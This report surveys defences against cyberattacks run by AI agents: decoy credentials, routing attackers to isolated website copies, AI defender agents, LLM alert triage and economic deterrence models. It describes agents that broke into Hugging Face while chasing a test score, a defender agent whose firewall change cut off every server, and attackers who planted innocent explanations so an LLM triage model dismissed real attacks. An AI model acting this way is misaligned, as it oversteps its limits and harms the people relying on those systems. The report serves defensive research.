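Against groups of AI agents, the slow part was waiting for an agent to use the fake key that the gateway had served it. Three agents lost their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving the key. The rest of the group kept theirs because the gateway could tell agents apart by their signed identities, which real attackers don't carry. None of the agents stole anything, but all 90 of the group's attempts to export records went to an address that didn't exist, so the test doesn't show that cutting off three agents would have been enough to prevent theft.

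### Moving the attacker to a copy

A defender can also let a detected attacker carry on somewhere harmless. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* tests this on websites with known flaws. Before any attack, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents study the website's code. One lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely, and the other plans fake pages, endpoints and credentials.

A program called a router then classifies every client. It marks a client as a suspect if a request looks like a common attack or if the client asks for too many pages that don't exist. It confirms the client as an attacker if the client opens a decoy, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the predicted weak spots. From then on, the router sends all the client's new requests to an isolated copy of the website, where a successful exploit doesn't affect the real target.

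The table shows how many of the real websites each attacker broke into. The last column gives the results after the researchers added a third AI agent, which places more decoys during the attack, and some extra rules for confirming attackers.

| Attacker | Websites | No defence | Decoys and copy | With the extra agent and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX | the same 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
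| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The ARTEX result on the 40 websites comes from 31 valid runs. One website never started, setup failed on another, and the researchers excluded seven runs because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool. ARTEX didn't break into the real website in any of those seven. The researchers had designed the defence while observing Opus 4.8 on the same 40 websites, so the ARTEX results on new websites are more convincing. They ran each combination only once.

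Delay can't explain the protection. The router delayed its deceptive answers by two to four seconds, but ARTEX had 25% more time when the defence was running. ARTEX's exploits still worked on the copy in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. AgentSnare, by comparison, leaves the real target open to an agent that ignores the lure.

The important factor was how early the router confirmed the attacker, which typically took five or six requests and less than half a minute. In two of the 31 valid runs, requests carrying an attack reached the real website before confirmation, but the attacks failed both times.

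A more careful attacker might do better. The planning agents listed the vulnerable part of the website in only 22 of 39 plans. When they missed it, the router depended on ARTEX trying other things first. ARTEX always did so on the websites it could break into without a defence, but an attacker that already knows the flaw could use it in its first request.

An attacker can get around the defence even more simply by changing identity, because the router treats a new address or session as an unknown client. The tests didn't cover this, since each attacker had a separate entrance. The router confirms clients by their behaviour rather than their number of requests, and one ARTEX run sent over 31,000 requests to a nonexistent page before it opened a decoy. Even at the typical five or six requests per identity, an operator with 1,000 addresses could send several thousand requests to the real website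 before the router confirmed them all.

Planning the decoys cost a median of $2.02 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per website. The extra agent cost just under $2 per attack. The larger expense is probably the second copy of the website, which the owner has to run and keep isolated. The researchers didn't test whether blocking confirmed attackers would protect the website equally well. With a copy, the attacker may not realize it has been caught and so have no reason to switch identity, but that is also untested.

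### AI agents on the defending side

Defenders can also use agents, which might raise λ as much as attackers' agents reduce τ. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked practice networks while another agent defended them.

On two smaller networks, the attacker captured no target files when one defending agent had full control of every machine. Without that defender, it captured all six files on the first network, which had six machines, and 20 of 30 on the second, which was larger. The defender cost $2.81 on the first network and $1.31 on the second. On the second network, however, it set the firewalls to reject traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted only captured files, so the score doesn't reflect how this would have affected the people who needed those servers.

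They then used two more realistic exercises, one modelled on a company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. The small model in the table can run on an organization's own hardware.

| Exercise | Defender | First detection | Containment | Length of the attack | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | – | – | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | about 2 h | never | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
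| Company | Small model | about 20 min | never | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Two organizations | None | – | – | about 48 h in total | 16 |
| Two organizations | Opus 4.6 | 32 min | after 48 min | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Two organizations | Small model | never | never | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

In the company exercise, Opus 4.6, as the defender, made the attack take three times as long but still lost. It had about ten hours after first noticing the attacker but failed to remove it. Opus had changed the passwords for the company's network but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker logged in there and read them, so one mistake defeated two defences that were supposed to be separate.

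The small model detected the attacker much sooner, but the extra time did not help. It changed no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine.

Opus 4.6 defended successfully in the second exercise, blocking the attacker's address 16 minutes after detecting the attack. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block. But the attacker also took no machines when the small model was defending, even though that model never noticed the attack. Strong passwords and limits on failed logins were enough to hold the attacker off for four and a half hours. The defended networks also had to hold out for far less time than the undefended one, which was attacked for about 48 hours over several sessions.

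The defenders had a 30-minute head start and full knowledge of the networks. The attackers were noisy despite instructions to be stealthy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think this probably made detection look easier than it would be in practice.

### When the alarm is wrong

A defender can always detect more attacks by reacting to weaker signs, but will then also react to more innocent people. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this trade-off in a simulation of a large technology company. A set of simple rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1% of the attacks.

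AI can sort the alarms, but not safely by itself. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Attackers could make it dismiss more by writing innocent explanations into fields they controlled. A more cautious system, in which fixed rules limited what the model could dismiss, found 61% of the attacks with about six false alarms a day. It found 17% when the attacks were of types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. Delay does nothing against the attacks such a system misses, even if its average detection rate is high.

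Decoys should cause few false alarms, but legitimate AI agents may also take the bait. In one of Ghifiardi's group tests, an agent with an honest task had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the page with the fake key, used that key instead of its own, and lost its access. A legitimate agent in another test saw the fake key and didn't use it. Two cases can't establish a rate, but a company whose customers send agents to its website can no longer assume that everyone who takes the bait is an attacker.

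The harm from mistaking a customer for an attacker depends on how the defender responds. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a harmless program that followed links was never confirmed as an attacker in 117 runs, but it didn't log in, search or upload anything as real visitors do. The router never moves a client from the copy back to the real site, so a misjudged customer would stay on the copy and any order they placed there would not reach the real shop.

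*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that a person decide in advance which actions a machine may take without approval, and allow only those the organization can undo in time. Ghifiardi's 15-minute revocation fits this well, because a legitimate agent that makes a mistake can soon resume its task.

An attacker's agent can wait out each short revocation and come back up to 96 times a day. The revocation is still useful if somebody looks at the alarm and decides whether to make the revocation permanent before it expires. Without that review, it only works as another rate limit.

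## Does a higher cost deter attacks run by AI agents?

Deterrence means that an attacker decides not to attack, or stops, because the expected cost exceeds the expected gain. A defence can protect a network without deterring anyone. Attackers may try and fail (prevention), take longer to succeed (delay), or attack somebody else instead (displacement). The network's owner often can't tell which of these happened, because the logs don't show attacks that were never attempted.

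Dykstra and colleagues hoped that sludge would help deter attackers. They thought that many measures together could deter them, even if no single one did. They also counted "encouraging attackers to look elsewhere" as deterrence, although those attackers may then target another network.

### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money and makes many attempts, an attack is worthwhile if

p × G > C

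where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, derive the same condition for attacks on a defended target. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* adds that C has to include the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money, which people often forget to count.

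In a hypothetical case, a run costs $5, has a 1% chance of success and would bring in $10,000. To make such runs lose money on average, a defence would have to raise the cost above $100, cut the chance of success below 0.05% or reduce the payoff below $500.

| Situation | Cost of a run | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 | 1% | $100 | $95 |
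| A decoy absorbs half the calls, and the operator doubles the limit | $10 | 1% | $100 | $90 |
| Friction raises the cost twentyfold | $100 | 1% | $100 | $0 |
| Better protection cuts the chance of success | $5 | 0.05% | $5 | $0 |
| The same decoy plus some better protection | $10 | 0.1% | $10 | $0 |

Friction has to raise the cost of the attack twentyfold to make it unprofitable, but a decoy that absorbs half the calls only doubles the cost. Cutting the chance of success from 1% to 0.05% would also make the attack unprofitable. Friction can still help, because once the cost has doubled, the chance of success only has to fall to 0.1% (last row).

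AI agents make deterrence harder because their attacks cost so little compared with the gain from a success. In one of Bashir and colleagues' scenarios, an attack costs 45% of the gain, so a defence that works more than 55% of the time makes attacking unprofitable. In the $5 example, an attack costs 0.05% of the gain, so the defence has to work more than 99.95% of the time to make attacking unprofitable.

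Whether Economic Denial Security deters an attack also depends on the attack's chance of success. If an attack on a $10,000 target has a 10% chance of success, its expected gain is $1,000. Singh and colleagues' defence would then deter a person whose time is worth $50 an hour, because the corrected cost of the attack is $1,445. It would still not deter an operator whose agent can wait almost for free.

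### A cost increase wears off

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, tested whether an AI agent could steal enough money to cover the cost of running it. They chose smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically, because a simulator can show exactly how much money an attack would steal. In October 2025 they ran an agent based on GPT-5 once against each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. It found two new flaws that could be exploited for $3,694 in total, and the runs cost $3,476.

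Each run cost $1.22, for an expected gain of about $1.30. An extra eight cents per run would have wiped out the profit, so even light friction can deter attacks when margins are this thin. But a defender can't add friction in this case, because the contracts' code is public and an attacker can search it on a private copy of the blockchain, where nobody can slow the agent down or see it fail. The $3,476 total also leaves out the operator's time.

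The thin profit margin was likely to widen. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, in about six months. If the cost of a run fell as much, the GPT-5 agent's $1.22 would become 36 cents, and friction would have to more than triple that cost to deter the attack.

In the invented example, if a defender raised the cost from $5 to $100, it would fall to about $30 after six months and $9 after a year. If the trend continued, it would be back to $5 after about 15 months. Gains in efficiency would do little to reduce the cost of friction that makes an agent read a fixed amount of text, but falling token prices would still reduce it. Better models may also succeed more often. If the chance of success doubled to 2%, the cost would have to reach $200 to deter an attacker.

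Cheaper runs also make prevention a weaker deterrent. At 50 cents a run, attacking remains profitable until the chance of success falls below 0.005%. But a defence that blocks 99.95% of attacks still blocks them even if it doesn't deter attackers, whereas friction that doesn't deter attackers can only delay them.

### A model in which the defender moves first

The break-even condition treats the attacker's effort as fixed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) lets the attacker choose that effort. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing the damage after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw.

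The two sides race to find the same flaw. If the defender wins, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker wins, the attack pays until the defender repairs the damage. The attacker's expected profit is

(v ÷ μ) × r × a ÷ (r × a + m) − c × a

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attacker's search effort | the attacker chooses |
| r | Rate at which a unit of effort finds the flaw | 1 |
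| c | Cost of a unit of effort | 1 |
| v | Attacker's gain per unit of time inside | 4 |
| m | Rate at which the defender finds the flaw | 1 |
| μ (mu) | Rate at which the defender repairs a break-in | 1 |
| L | Defender's loss per unit of time | 8 |

The first unit of effort is the most productive. If it isn't worth its cost, no effort is, and this gives the threshold for deterrence:

m × μ ≥ v × r ÷ c

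In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4, so the attacker attacks. The break-in succeeds half the time, and the defender loses 4 on average. To deter the attacker by finding flaws faster, the defender would have to raise m from 1 to 4.

With the repair rate fixed, deterrence is the defender's best choice if a unit of m costs no more than L × c ÷ (2 × v × r), which equals 1 here. The next table shows the results of Majumdar and Chavan's formulas at four prices per unit of m.

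| Price of a unit of m | Cost of full deterrence | Defender's best choice | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | Deter | 3.00 |
| 1.2 | 3.60 | Buy 1.78 units and accept some break-ins | 3.47 |
| 1.5 | 4.50 | Buy 0.78 units and accept more break-ins | 3.83 |
| 2 | 6.00 | Buy nothing | 4.00 |

At a price of 1.2, making every attacker give up costs a defender less than doing nothing, but stopping short of full deterrence is better still. Full deterrence can therefore be a poor goal even when it is affordable.

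Friction enters this model mainly through c, which Majumdar and Chavan treat as given. Doubling c from 1 to 2 doesn't deter the attacker, but it cuts the attacker's optimal effort by 59%, the chance of a break-in from 50% to 29%, and the defender's expected loss from 4 to 2.34. So friction can be worth having even when it deters no one, a benefit that the simple break-even condition leaves out. Without faster discovery or repair, deterring the attacker would take a fourfold increase in c.

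Some of the model's assumptions fit AI agents badly. The attacker pays for all the search effort upfront, but an operator pays for tokens as the agent uses them and can stop at any time. If the attacker pays only while the race lasts, the threshold becomes

μ ≥ v × r ÷ c

and m drops out. Finding flaws faster then can't deter by itself, because an attacker who loses the race early has spent very little. This assumes the attacker notices that the race is over. An agent that keeps working in a decoy doesn't notice, so its operator goes on paying.

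Majumdar and Chavan also assume that the attacker sees the defence before deciding. An operator can often discover a login limit by testing it, but a hidden decoy can't deter an operator who doesn't know about it. Their game has one attacker and one opportunity, so it leaves out displacement. It models attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document, and its numbers are illustrative.

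*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contains another model in which better prevention reduces an attacker's investment in new capabilities much more than higher cost does. The investment is inversely proportional to its cost but falls exponentially as prevention improves. In the worked example, prevention cuts the investment from 4.0 to 0.07. Cost alone would have to rise about 57-fold to do the same. This difference follows from the mathematical form the model assumes, so it isn't evidence about real attackers. A unit of prevention might also be very expensive.

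### Sending the attacker next door

Suppose a criminal expects a profit of $95 from attacking one network and $60 from attacking another. If the criminal has time for only one attack, they will choose the first network. That network's owner can divert them to the second by adding friction that costs the attacker a little more than $35, which is much less than the $95 needed to make the attack unprofitable.

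An operator with enough agents can attack both networks at once. The owner's $35 then protects nobody, though it doesn't harm the neighbour, who would have been attacked anyway. Displacement happens only when the attacker is short of something, such as time, accounts or people to review the results. AI agents ease some of these shortages, so moderate friction may become less useful even to a defender who doesn't mind attacks moving to someone else.

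Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, considers an attacker who picks the target with the highest expected value, so a moderately vulnerable bank may be more attractive than a wide-open shop. Bono argues that organisations spend too much on private defences, which partly redirect attacks to others, and too little on sharing signs of attack, which would help everyone. He presents this as an economic argument that he hasn't formally derived. The argument applies less to an operator who has the resources to attack every profitable target.

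If every organisation added the same friction, an attacker would have no easier target to move to. The total number of attacks could then fall, but attackers would give up only the attacks that the friction made unprofitable.

### Criminals with many possible victims

Criminals who attack thousands of organisations waste most of their effort on targets that yield nothing. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls these the attacker's false positives. If a fraction d of targets is worth attacking, attacking all of them pays only when

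d > C ÷ (G + C)

where G is now the net gain from a success. If 1% of targets are worth attacking, a success has to bring in 99 times what a failed attack costs.

Most attackers try to pick out promising targets, which gets harder as such targets become rarer. They have to restrict themselves to targets they are nearly certain of and give up on many victims they could have robbed. Herley calculates that making good targets ten times rarer can cut the number of victims a thousandfold. This is a strong argument for decoys and better basic security, since both reduce the share of targets that are good. It also suggests that friction works best on attackers who can't tell which targets are worth the effort.

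Many possible attacks never happened because they took too much work for each victim, and cheap AI agents may change that. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of bank customers who use their dog's name as a password. An attacker could get into a few accounts this way, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. An agent may be able to do some of that research for pennies. Friction might restore part of the lost protection by raising that cost.

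### One valuable victim

Friction matters much less to a criminal who has found a high-value victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put work into each victim need victims of above-average value and a way to identify them. A large company that publishes its revenue meets both conditions.

Suppose a ransomware group has a 5% chance of getting $1 million from a company, so the attack is worth $50,000 on average. At 4 cents a call, a run of 10,000 calls costs $400, and a decoy that doubles this to $800 won't affect the group's decision to attack. Paying someone $50 an hour to supervise for a 40-hour week adds only $2,000.

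The defender would do better to reduce the attacker's gain or chance of success. Good backups lower the ransom a victim is willing to pay. If they cut the expected payment to $100,000, the attack is worth $45,000 less to the attacker, a far bigger loss than the token costs any decoy in the published experiments could impose. The attack would still be profitable, though, so a group with no better option would still attack.

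### States with a mission

A state that wants a particular ministry's documents can't get them from another victim, and no market price shows how much the state values them. In Bono's model, complex attacks are no longer worthwhile above a certain threshold, because a defender who connects the traces they leave in different systems is likely to detect the attacks. Bono writes that a state pursuing a valuable target will switch at this threshold to simpler attacks that leave fewer traces, rather than abandon the target.

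Friction may lead AI agents to switch to simpler methods instead of stopping their attacks. VAPOR PANDA's agents did something similar when they avoided monitored machines but kept attacking. The switch can still benefit the defender if the simpler methods do less damage.

American officials have described similar aims. Dykstra and colleagues quote the NSA's Chief of Adversary Defeat as wanting to "aggravate, disrupt the adversary" and make them change their schedule, but admitting that this "doesn't mean we're going to stop them". This supports using friction to delay attacks, which can be worthwhile if the attacker's mission has a deadline, such as an election, after which the stolen material loses much of its value.

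### An agent that nobody told to attack

A higher cost can't deter an operator when nobody ordered the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face chose which leads to follow and which to drop, but they were trying to get a better result on a test, and OpenAI paid for the tokens. Making the attack more expensive would have raised OpenAI's bill, but the agents would still have had the same goal.

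An accidental attack, which no person intended, ends when the agent reaches its goal, hits a limit, meets a stopping rule or loses its access. If a decoy absorbs half of the agent's calls, the agent has fewer left for the real target before it hits its limit, and no person is there to raise the limit for a valuable target. A decoy may therefore work better against an accidental attack than against a deliberate one, unless the agents warn each other about it.

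Companies that run AI agents respond to costs. The prospect of lawsuits, lost customers or tighter regulation could lead them to set stricter limits on their agents and watch them more closely. This would deter careless testing, because people decide how agents are tested. But companies bear these costs long after the intrusion, and the target's rate limits and decoys don't cause them.

### What an operator can't copy

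The strongest argument for friction as a deterrent is that it makes attackers give up what they could have gained from other victims, which is an opportunity cost. With AI agents, this cost depends on resources that the operator can't easily get more of.

Suppose an operator has one account with a model provider, the account's allowance covers ten runs a day, and each run makes an average profit of $95. A decoy that uses up half the allowance prevents five runs a day, which costs the operator $475. If the operator could open another account, the loss would be little more than the price of the extra tokens. Identity checks and quick suspensions by the provider therefore make a decoy on somebody else's network more costly to attackers. A tarpit wouldn't have the same effect, because an agent uses hardly any of its allowance while it waits.

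Checking false findings can cost an operator more than tokens do. The AgentSnare experiment recorded about 3.6 false claims per attempt. If a person whose time is worth $50 an hour spends half an hour checking each claim, that adds $90 per attempt. With the doubled model cost of $10, a run in the invented example would cost $100, which is the break-even point. At five minutes per claim, the checks add only $15. This cost will last only as long as people have to do the checking, and an operator could have another agent test the stolen passwords instead.

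Turning access into money has its own bottlenecks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit people, known as money mules, to receive the money and send it on in a form the bank can't recover. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that a mule is good for only one or two transfers before transfers start to bounce, and that recruiting mules limits this kind of theft more than stealing passwords does. Using AI agents to steal more passwords therefore doesn't help a thief who has too few mules. Slower transfers and closer checks on new recipients would add friction at the step where thieves are already most limited.

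### Has friction made anyone give up?

There is good evidence that costs affect which attacks human criminals choose. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that developing an exploit has a large initial cost, so attackers reuse the ones they have. The model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data from two million attack signatures fit these predictions.

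But these attackers were still attacking, even though they were selective about their tools. AI can also reduce the cost of an exploit, and an attacker can spread that cost over thousands of victims. Friction works differently because the attacker has to face it again at each network that has it.

The claims that sanctions slowed ransomware in 2022 are also about human groups. Rob Joyce of the NSA, who reported a decline in attacks, told The Cipher Brief that criminals in Russia were complaining that sanctions had made it harder to pay for the Western servers they used in attacks. His account is secondhand, and the war in Ukraine may have disrupted the groups in other ways. It supports the idea that payment and infrastructure are bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that delays on a victim's network deter attackers, whether or not they use AI.

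The closest case involving AI comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills who used at least two commercial AI services. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, they broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a network, in over 55 countries. They got in by trying common passwords on login pages that the owners had left open to the internet and protected with only a password.

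AWS reports that when the attackers met stronger defences, they "simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting". In their notes, they recorded patched services, closed ports, and flaws that didn't exist in the victim's version of the software. They concluded that one victim's most important systems were well protected and that they had no way in.

This is displacement caused by ordinary prevention. The attackers ran out of methods that might work, and nothing in AWS's account suggests that delays, rate limits or decoys discouraged them or made the attack too expensive. People also directed the attack throughout, using AI to write tools and make plans, and they struggled when the plans didn't fit what they found. A more capable agent might have found another way in, or kept trying for longer because each failure would have used so few resources.

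There seems to be no published case in which an attacker using AI gave up or changed targets because of deliberate friction. It may still have happened, since such decisions are hard to observe. AWS could see why these attackers moved on because they left their plans and notes on a server that anyone could read. In a victim's logs, an operator who decided the attack wasn't worth the money would look much like an agent that had reached its token limit.
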